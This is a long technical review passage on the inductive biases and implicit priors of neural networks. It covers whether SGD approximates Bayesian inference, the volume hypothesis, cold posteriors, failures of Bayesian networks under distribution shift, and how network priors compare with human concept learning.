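The setting for the random weights also determines where SGD starts, so the chaotic network might have done worse because of its training rather than its prior. Mingard and colleagues checked this by predicting the outcome without training. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. The predictions were close to the complexities that SGD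 produced in both kinds of network, so SGD did not make up for the weaker prior.

Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images also generalised worse the further they were into the chaotic regime, though they were too large for the same prediction to be made. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own, especially by learning features.

Changing the activation function also changes the preference. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the activation function that generalised best on each of more than 20 datasets. For image classification, the learned activations were barely better than ReLUs. On 16 tabular datasets, where standard networks generally do worse than decision trees, they closed the gap. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly,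 and the learned activations made such jumps easier to represent. The preference of ReLU networks for simple functions, whose outputs vary little between examples, therefore suits images but not some tables.

### Does SGD sample from the posterior?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether SGD follows this prior. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to classify 10,000 handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times from different random weights, stopping each run when the network first made no training errors. They then recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways, and treated networks that gave identical labels as computing the same function.

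Drawing random networks until some fit 10,000 examples would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior from a Gaussian process, which exactly describes a random network's functions only when its layers are infinitely wide. They could sample from its posterior directly with squared-error loss, but needed a further approximation for cross-entropy.

The two distributions were similar. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in each. For these labellings, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average probability over all labellings is about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations in other settings, training at least 10,000 networks in each. These settings included convolutional networks that classified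 pictures of clothing, an LSTM that classified film reviews, and four other optimisers, among them Adam.

Part of this agreement follows from agreement on individual images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so multiplying the probabilities for individual images gives a good estimate of the probability of a whole labelling. Two learners with similar error rates on each of the 100 images would therefore also assign similar probabilities to whole labellings. The experiment shows that SGD and the Gaussian process tend to misclassify the same images, which is a real similarity, but it is a match between about 100 error rates rather than 10³⁰ separate probabilities.

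Training choices had smaller effects, which Mingard and colleagues call second-order. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14%. But with squared-error loss, larger batches improved generalisation. The choice of optimiser also mattered slightly. Adam and Adagrad produced one pattern of probabilities, and RMSprop and Adadelta produced another. These differences are tiny compared with the hundreds of orders of magnitude over which the posterior varies, but a user would notice an increase in error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

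The match between the trained networks and the Gaussian process was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. Mingard and colleagues suggest that training should reach a function from a large region of starting parameters when the region of parameters that computes it is vastly larger than those of its rivals. Noisy labels make the latter regions less unequal in size, so other influences on training matter more. This argument is heuristic, and they do not present it as a proof.

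The experiments also covered only two-class tasks. The test sets had just 50 or 100 examples, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks needed. The layers were wide to keep the networks close to the Gaussian process. Since the test images came from the same source as the training images, the results don't show whether SGD and the posterior would agree under distribution shift.

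### Guessing weights at random

For very small training sets, researchers can avoid the Gaussian process and sample real networks by guessing weights and checking whether they fit the data. The number of guesses needed rises steeply with the size of the training set. Matching 16 two-class labels by coin tosses would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and matching 32 would take about 4 billion.

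Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used this method to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well take up much more of weight space than other solutions that fit the training data. After correcting for the overall size of the weights, they found that random networks and SGD-trained networks with similar losses had similar test accuracy. They concluded that the architecture explains most of the generalisation and that SGD's bias is secondary.

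Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute the similarity between SGD and random sampling to how Chiang's group initialised SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialisation, which draws each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and random sampling averaged 82.8%. With the standard, smaller initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients become tiny soon after the network fits the data, and SGD practically stops. Random sampling is unaffected because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class it predicts.

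Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Widening the layers improved the networks trained with SGD but barely changed the random ones, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made both worse, which suggests that the architecture causes this effect. Their result shows that good solutions can be rare among those that fit 16 images, but such a small training set rules out very few functions.

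Other researchers have found support for the volume hypothesis with more data. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimated the volume of weight space at each level of accuracy for a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Most of the volume with zero training error had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics on a wider range of tasks. In many cases, the largest volume of low-loss solutions generalised at least as well as carefully tuned SGD, though in one example the advantage disappeared in wide networks.

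Sampling by volume may also produce more robust networks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled this way with networks trained by AdamW, both on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number). After both memorised additional noisy data, the sampled networks still had about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

### Measuring the volume as data accumulate

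The conflicting experiments used training sets of very different sizes. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested sizes in between, using networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. Their smallest network had about 76,000 weights, too many to check every combination. They instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from pairs of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit all pairs equally often indicates roughly how many networks have each pair. The longest run still took 645 hours.

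The table shows test accuracy on MNIST for the base model, the simplest of the three architectures. For random networks, it gives the most common accuracy among interpolating solutions. Both trained versions used Adam and a method for training binary weights. Gradient descent used every training example at each step, while SGD used small batches.

| Training images | Random interpolating networks | Gradient descent | SGD |
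|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's lead over random sampling shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, who used very few examples, found a large advantage for SGD, while Yang and colleagues often found none.

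The conclusion depends partly on how one measures the advantage. Gradient descent's advantage grew with more data when measured by the ratio of errors. With 30 images, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained with gradient descent, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. The same ratio for SGD fell from 1.6 to 1.4. For a deeper network on MNIST, gradient descent's lead in points did not shrink steadily, falling from 25.7 to 8.3 with 300 images and then rising to 12.6 with 600. Extrapolating from these small binary networks to the networks people use would be risky.

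Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume explains good generalisation. How well a solution generalises depends on the new cases as well as on the weights and training data. They think that when the true function is simple, good solutions occupy a large volume because the architecture favours simple functions.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove an error bound for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can compute the true function, and a learner picks uniformly among all the weight settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, that fit n examples. With high probability, the learner's error rate is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound holds because the large network can contain the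 small one in an enormous number of ways, and small changes to the weights hardly affect the large network's outputs.

The theorem also covers corrupted labels, but if a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is of order Wq, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is therefore informative only when well under 0.1% of labels are wrong. The result shows that a network can generalise even if the optimiser does not favour solutions that generalise, but it does not establish how closely SGD resembles a uniform choice.

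### Singular learning theory and SGD's steady state

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes the volume around a solution more precisely. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the region is a strip and λ is ½. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10.

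When two regions fit n examples equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples, the strip gets about 100 times as much probability as the disc. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) explains that exact Bayesian inference therefore concentrates on the most degenerate solutions, which also generalise best in the long run.

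SGD is a different procedure from Bayesian inference, but the noise in its gradients relates the two. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to downhill steps, and eventually visits each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to e^(−loss/T), where the temperature T depends on the strength of the noise. At the right temperature, this is the Bayesian posterior. At other temperatures, it is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power other than 1. If two settings have posterior probabilities of 80% and 20% under a flat prior, halving the exponent changes them to 67% and 33%, and doubling it changes them to 94% and 6%.

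*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses this idea to choose a constant learning rate at which SGD approximates the posterior around an optimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that the match requires noise of the same strength in every direction and at every setting of the weights. SGD's noise usually varies with both. The result in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also requires small batches and noise that changes only slowly with the weights.

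Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, extend the analysis to degenerate solutions, which they model as a porous material through which SGD diffuses. Late in training, the weights move more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. In one small language model, they took about eight times as long to move twice as far, where ordinary diffusion would take four times as long. The speed depends on λ and on how much of the low-loss region SGD can actually reach. If SGD settles into a local steady state, its distribution is proportional to

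e^(−γL/D),

where L is the loss, γ sets the strength of the downhill pull, and D measures how freely the weights diffuse in that region. This is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on the local geometry, so SGD can give a region more or less probability than the posterior does because some regions are harder to reach.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this on small networks that separated two interlocking crescents of points. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than an approximate Bayesian sampler did, but after they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions were almost identical. They chose the length scale in this correction to best match SGD's results, so the test is weaker than a prediction made in advance. Their experiments on larger language and image networks tested how the weights spread, but not whether they matched the posterior. The theory assumes large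 batches and plain SGD, and it doesn't fully cover Adam.

The formula contains the loss but no separate prior, so within one region it corresponds to a uniform prior over the weights. The formula doesn't determine which region SGD enters. Under squared error, the gradient noise vanishes once a network fits every example exactly, so SGD stops at the first such solution it reaches instead of spreading out over the region.

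## Would exact Bayesian inference over the weights generalise better?

Exact Bayesian inference would predict better on average than a single trained network if the prior were right, but researchers usually choose priors over weights for convenience. In one test that took a great deal of computation, Bayesian averaging beat ordinary training on normal test images but not on corrupted ones. The training data leave many weights undetermined, and exact inference leaves those weights as random as they were under the prior.

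### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each one, and its prediction is an average over the resulting posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Here p(y | x, w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the answer y for the input x. In practice, researchers sample weights from the posterior and average the resulting networks' predictions. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) presents the method as a response to overconfidence, among other problems. When the sampled networks disagree about a case, the average is less certain than any one of them.

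Averaging over the posterior should predict better than a single fitted network if the prior is right, meaning that the real labels behave as though they came from a network drawn from the prior. Suppose 60% of the networks drawn from the posterior label a new image "dog". Giving "dog" a probability of 0.6 then has the lowest possible expected log loss, 0.67. A single fitted network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.85.

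### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that the true posterior predicted worse than a deliberately distorted one. They trained an image network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, and a text network on film reviews from the website IMDB, which it had to classify as positive or negative. They sampled weights by Langevin dynamics and varied the temperature T of the distribution

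p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

A temperature of T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, and lower temperatures give a more concentrated, "cold" one. T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. As T approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain.

On both CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, the posterior at T = 1 did worse than a single network trained with SGD, which reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results improved clearly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged networks beat both the T = 1 posterior and the SGD network. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had often used cold posteriors, in some cases by mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

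Errors in the sampling could have produced this result, so they tested for several. When they generated artificial data from small random networks, which made the prior correct by construction, T = 1 gave the best predictions, as the theory requires. Changing the batch size did not remove the advantage of cold posteriors on the real tasks, and they estimated that drawing unlimited samples would not remove it either. To check whether sampling destroyed a useful bias of SGD, they trained a network with SGD, sampled for 500 passes through the data and then returned to SGD, after which the network recovered its original accuracy.

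The prior seemed a more likely cause. Each network that Wenzel and colleagues drew from it typically assigned almost all the CIFAR-10 training images to just a few classes. Nobody who knew the dataset had ten classes would expect this before seeing the labels. But changing the variance of the Gaussian prior did not remove the effect, so although they had evidence that the prior was at fault, they did not show how to fix it.

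### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that is more accurate but needs far more computation. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for a fixed time, and accepts or rejects the end point in a way that corrects for errors in the simulation. Every step of the simulation uses the whole training set.

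For CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues ran the method on 512 of Google's TPU chips and collected 720 samples from three separate runs, or chains. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the total computation equalled more than 60 million ordinary passes through the data. They used T = 1 and did not randomly flip and crop the training images, a common practice called data augmentation.

The table shows accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images and on versions with noise, blur and other corruptions. The deep ensemble averages 50 networks trained with SGD from different initial weights. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) samples the posterior less accurately but needs less computation.

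| Method | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| Single SGD network | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80% |

HMC's lead over a single network on normal images is large, but most of it seems to come from averaging, since the deep ensemble is only about one percentage point behind. None of these networks used data augmentation. The SGD network in the study by Wenzel and colleagues did, and it reached 92.22% accuracy, higher than HMC here. The networks and training sets differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training a network to label a flipped horse as a horse can improve accuracy more than exact inference without augmentation.

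The study also measured how closely methods that need less compute match the posterior's predictions. On normal test images, the single SGD network predicted the same class as HMC 85% of the time, and the deep ensemble did so 92% of the time. Even one HMC chain matched the other two only 94% of the time. The ensemble is the fairer comparison, because a single network drawn from the posterior would also differ from the posterior average. On this measure, SGD from many starting points comes fairly close to Bayesian inference, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of SGD with a Gaussian process. On corrupted images, however, the ensemble matched HMC only 79% of the time.

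Izmailov and colleagues found no advantage for cold posteriors on the film reviews, where T = 1 gave the highest accuracy of the temperatures they tried. Three priors over the weights gave similar accuracies, between 86.3% and 86.9%. The researchers take this as a sign that the architecture does more than the weight prior to determine the prior over functions.

### Competing explanations for cold posteriors

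Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. With random flips and crops, the network trains on many versions of each image, but the likelihood formula counts each image once, so a lower temperature may partly compensate for the uncounted evidence. When they ran the code from the earlier study without augmentation, the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues had tried something similar and concluded that the effect remained, though they called the result slightly inconclusive.

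Augmentation cannot explain the result for film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not augment the text. The two groups used the same text network but different samplers and, in their main experiments, different prior variances (1 and 1/40). Either difference could explain their disagreement. Seth Nabarro and colleagues also found that the effect can persist when the likelihood treats augmentation properly, according to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026).

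Another explanation is that standard priors overestimate how noisy the labels are. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that this happens on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, whose labels are high quality. Giving a training label a probability of 0.7 implies that a second labeller would choose a different one 30% of the time, but people who know these datasets would expect to learn little from relabelling the images. Cooling raises the network's confidence in the labels, so the cooled posterior may represent these people's beliefs better than the formal posterior does.

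The one-observation example, with input (1, 2) and output 5, shows how cooling can amount to a change of beliefs. If the prior on each weight and the noise both have variance 1, cooling to T = 0.1 gives exactly the same posterior as setting both variances to 0.1 without cooling. The average weights stay at (0.83, 1.67), and their variance falls by a factor of ten. Adlam and colleagues point out that a similar equivalence holds for Gaussian process regression at any positive temperature, but not directly for classification.

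Careful data selection has a related effect. Suppose a dataset includes only images on which five independent labellers agreed. Each label then represents five matching answers, whose joint probability is that of one answer raised to the fifth power. Counting the label once underweights the evidence, and cooling the likelihood to T = 0.2 would correct this. But curated labels cannot be the only reason cold posteriors perform better. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that used Bayesian networks to learn simplified Atari games also scored higher at lower temperatures, although nobody labels the data in these games.

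To compare the influence of the prior with that of the approximation, Cheng and colleagues trained image networks without augmentation on three datasets, using four families of prior, seven methods of approximate inference and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The family of prior made little difference, even though some had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the inference method mattered much more. Cold posteriors helped greatly with mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, but made little difference to ensembles whose members repel one another.

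The one-observation example shows why independent Gaussians might need cooling. With noise of variance 1, the exact posterior variances of the two weights are 0.83 and 0.33. The weights are negatively correlated, so their errors partly cancel in the prediction for the training input, which has a variance of 0.83. The best mean-field approximation has smaller weight variances, 0.5 and 0.2, but it ignores the correlation, so the variance of the same prediction rises to 1.3. Cooling to T = 0.64 would bring it back to 0.83. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by James Odgers and colleagues, which found that mean-field methods in general have too little variance in the weights and too much in the predictions.

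This does not rule out the prior as a cause, because Cheng and colleagues tested only simple families of priors with fixed settings, all of which treat the weights in much the same way. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues had earlier found, using a more accurate sampler, that heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect.

Lucius Bushnaq argues in an essay, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, that even the HMC results may not represent the true posterior. The HMC chains gave similar predictions, but some of their weights had clearly different distributions. A correct sampler should spend more time in larger regions of weight space, which tend to contain simpler functions. If the chains jump between regions at rates that don't reflect the regions' sizes, they oversample small regions, whose solutions probably generalise worse.

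Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the chains do not mix perfectly in weight space and that nobody can prove they have converged. But different weight distributions are not always a problem, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Bushnaq also starts from the claim that the HMC networks generalised worse than SGD, which is false for normal test images. HMC lost its advantage only on corrupted images, where a simpler explanation exists that does not depend on the sampler.

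### Weights the data leave undetermined

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why Bayesian networks do badly on corrupted images. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average was 44% accurate, while an ordinary network with a penalty on large weights was 69% accurate. The gap also appeared on images from a different source than the training data. Convolutional Bayesian networks trained on handwritten digits were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on photographs of house numbers.

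The cause is clearest in MNIST, where the pixels near the border are zero in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so the training data contain no information about it and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each network drawn from the posterior therefore has a random weight there, whereas ordinary training with weight decay shrinks that weight to zero.

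Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives a signal of 1 from the digit, and noise raises 100 border pixels from 0 to 0.5. Under a standard Gaussian prior, these pixels add a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The unit then outputs 0 in about 42% of the sampled networks and often far too much in the others. Its average output is 2.5, whereas in the network with weight decay it still outputs 1. In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel in the mean prediction. ReLUs prevent this cancellation because they set negative values to 0 and keep positive ones.

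The same thing happens whenever a weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for example, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. Adding noise to an image breaks many such regularities, while rotating or shifting it mostly preserves them. Accordingly, Bayesian networks did worst on noisy images and were most competitive on rotated, shifted or rescaled ones.

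This problem comes from the prior, under which a border pixel is no less likely to matter than a central one, and the data contain no evidence against that assumption. More accurate sampling would not solve the problem, because the result is a theorem about the exact posterior. Correct updating from a convenient weight prior is therefore not enough to produce good beliefs.

Ordinary training does better here because zero is a good guess for the weights on irrelevant pixels. It would be a bad guess if the border had started to carry useful information. The advantage also depends mainly on explicit weight decay. Without it, the undetermined weights keep their random initial values, as in linear regression. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average networks that each have small weights in these directions.

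Izmailov and colleagues tried heavy-tailed priors, which did not solve the problem. They also tried cooling the posterior to T = 0.01, which improved performance under some kinds of noise but worsened it under other corruptions, and the average gain was small. A new prior for the first layer, with covariance αΣ + εI, worked better. Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. This prior lets weights vary freely only in directions in which the inputs vary. With it, Bayesian networks were competitive with deep ensembles in two of the three main settings, though they still did worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast. The third setting needed a further change to the prior.

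### Gaussian priors in large networks

Larger networks have more directions that the data leave undetermined. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) study how a Gaussian prior behaves in these directions in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. They use "prior conformity" to mean the tendency of individual weights to have nearly the same distribution after training as before.

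In their simplest example, M hidden units together compute a single slope,

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_M v_M)x,

where uₘ and vₘ are the weights entering and leaving unit m. Suppose the data show that the slope is 1. For large M, each weight has a mean of 0 and almost exactly its prior variance, so someone who looked at one weight at a time might conclude that the network had learned nothing. But the covariance between uₘ and vₘ is 1/M. With 100 units, each pair contributes 0.01 on average, and the contributions add up to the correct slope. What the network has learned is in the relations between weights. Kobialka and colleagues also found substantial correlations between the weights of larger networks that performed well.

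Prior conformity is harmless in this example because moving weight from one unit to another leaves the function the same for every input. Changing the weights on the border pixels, however, leaves the outputs on the training images the same but affects the outputs on new ones. A standard Gaussian prior treats both kinds of freedom alike, so predictions can suffer when the training data leave the weights on some inputs undetermined, though adding redundant units need not harm them.

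The work also gives some reason for optimism about sampling. The posteriors of larger networks looked smoother and less fragmented, and in two examples prediction quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. However, the theory mainly covers fully connected ReLU networks, and parts of it apply only near good solutions. Even with a perfect sampler, we would still have to choose a prior. Kobialka and colleagues note that wherever the likelihood is flat, the prior alone determines how the posterior spreads its probability.

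### Relying on SGD instead of a penalty

Standard variational inference minimises the expected loss plus a KL divergence term that explicitly penalises departures from the prior. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2026) drop this term in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*. They initialise a Gaussian distribution over the weights at the prior, then use SGD to adjust its mean and covariance to lower the expected loss.

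In linear regression with more weights than examples, the distribution over the weights does not shrink to a single point, because SGD changes it only in directions that affect the training predictions. Wenger and colleagues prove that SGD ends at the distribution closest to the prior among all those whose predictions fit the training data with no uncertainty. They measure closeness by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which for two Gaussians combines the distance between their means with the difference between their covariances.

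In the one-observation example, this method starts from a standard Gaussian, gives a mean of (1, 2) and keeps a variance of 1 in the perpendicular direction. The prediction for the new input (1, 0) therefore has mean 1 and variance 0.8, which is exactly the Bayesian answer for a noise-free observation.

The new method does not always match exact inference. If the prior gives the second weight a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, exact inference attributes more of the output to the second input, and its prediction for (1, 0) falls to 0.29. The new method still predicts 1 because its updates to the mean ignore the prior's covariance. It also removes all uncertainty at the training inputs even when the labels are noisy, whereas exact inference would keep some.

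The theorems cover only linear models, but Wenger and colleagues also tested the method on image networks. They made only the first and last layers uncertain, and most of the networks started from pretrained weights. The method's test error was similar to that of other approximate Bayesian methods, and it used as little as about 10% more time and memory than ordinary training. Deep ensembles made fewer errors overall, but the method gave better uncertainty estimates on corrupted images.

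The method keeps the starting distribution in any direction in which the training data never vary, just as exact inference keeps the prior, so in principle it could have the same trouble with border pixels. The good results on corrupted images may depend on the pretrained weights and on the restricted covariance, which lets the weights vary in only a limited number of directions.

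## How does a network's prior differ from a person's?

People already know a good deal about objects, causes and other people's purposes, so some rules seem absurd to them before they see any data. A network with random initial weights has almost none of this knowledge. It tends to learn functions that its architecture and training make easy to reach, so it may end up with a rule that any person would reject. Experiments on images give some support to this contrast, but the best-known result, that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, has weakened as the tests have improved. Human beliefs are also an imperfect standard, because people do not update exactly as Bayes' rule requires and do not all start from the same prior.

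### The number game

Psychologists infer a person's prior from how the person generalises, because they can't observe it directly. They choose a set of hypotheses, a prior and a likelihood, and check whether the resulting Bayesian predictions match people's answers. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* used a game in which a hidden computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100. Players see a few randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, then rate how likely it is to accept others.

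After seeing only the number 16, the eight participants gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0, even though the examples also fit the rules "even numbers" and "numbers below 80".

Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 hypotheses, each of them a set of numbers. Half of the prior probability goes to mathematical sets such as even numbers, multiples of ten and powers of two, and the other half goes to intervals such as 16 to 23. The model assumes that the examples are random members of the true set, so the probability of n examples under a set h is

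P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

if h contains them all, and 0 otherwise. Here |h| is the number of members in the set. Smaller sets that contain the data therefore get more likelihood, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle.

There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, counting from 2. The single example 16 is therefore about eight times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". With four examples the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

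The size principle gives this answer only when combined with the prior. The set "powers of two except 4 and 32" contains just the four examples, so its likelihood is five times as high as that of "powers of two". But it is not among the 5,083 hypotheses in Tenenbaum's model, so its prior probability is zero. People seem to rule out such sets too.

No simple mathematical rule fitted the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20. The posterior is then spread over many intervals of similar size, and the average over them falls off gradually on either side of the examples, as people's ratings did. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that kept only the smallest consistent set accounted for 47%. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, later found support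 for the principle in varied datasets.

The principle relies on knowing how the examples were chosen. If a player had picked the four numbers and the program had only accepted them, its answers would be equally certain under every set containing all four, so the answers would give no reason to prefer powers of two to even numbers. Ordinary classifier training resembles this case, because the loss depends on the probability of the labels given the inputs and does not depend on how the inputs were chosen.

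Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested language models on the same game, giving OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of examples in its prompt. After a single example, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a mathematical property with it. The version of the Bayesian model that best matched o1-mini kept only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which after one example is the set containing only that number. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the standard Bayesian model as people were. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model generalised less systematically. All four models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

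### Huskies on snow

A thought experiment about dog breeds shows what else people know in advance. It comes from discussions of imitative generalisation, a later name for Christiano's proposal to learn a better prior. A network learns to name breeds from labelled photographs. Every husky in the training set stands on snow, but some of the huskies it must label later stand on grass. One rule that fits the training data is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a picture shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white.

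If no other breed in the training set stands on snow, both rules predict every label correctly, so such photographs don't change the ratio of their probabilities. A learner whose prior favoured the white-half rule by 20 to 1 still favours it by 20 to 1, however many it sees.

People can reject the white-half rule without ever having seen a husky:

- They see a dog in front of a background, and they expect a label to name the object in the picture.
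- They know that a dog's breed comes from its parents and that snow has no effect on it.
- If the rule were true, a dog could change breed by walking indoors, which contradicts what a breed is.
- They can explain the coincidence. Owners take huskies out in the snow and like to photograph them there, so the snow reflects how people collected the data.

An untrained network has no knowledge of objects, causes, logic or agents, except for the little its architecture may supply. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which helps it recognise a dog wherever the dog stands. But nothing in the filters marks the dog, rather than the ground beneath it, as the reason for the label.

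The white-half rule is also simpler for a network. The brightness of the lower half is a weighted sum of pixels, which a single layer can compute, while recognising a wolf-like dog in any pose takes many layers. In English, "looks like a wolf" is a short description because speaker and listener already have the concept of a wolf. A person and a network may therefore both favour simple rules and still choose different ones, because a rule that is short in English can take many layers to compute.

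One photograph of a husky on grass would shift the odds between the two rules more than thousands more of huskies on snow. If 1% of labels are wrong, a photograph of a dog on grass with the label "husky" is 99 times as probable under the dog rule as under the white-half rule. This would turn odds of 20 to 1 against the dog rule into odds of about 5 to 1 in its favour. A real network would probably use both cues to some extent, like the networks that learned digits with a bright pixel added.

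### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) compared how people and networks classify pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 64%, whereas people tend to go by the shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard CNNs choose the texture on 70–80% of trials. ResNet-50 learned to use shape when it was trained on pictures with altered textures, so its architecture did not force it to prefer texture.

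Later studies found faults in the test. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which increases the amount of texture in the picture. When the *Visual Anagrams* study removed the texture from the background, ordinary networks' measured shape preference rose as much as it would have from training on altered textures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

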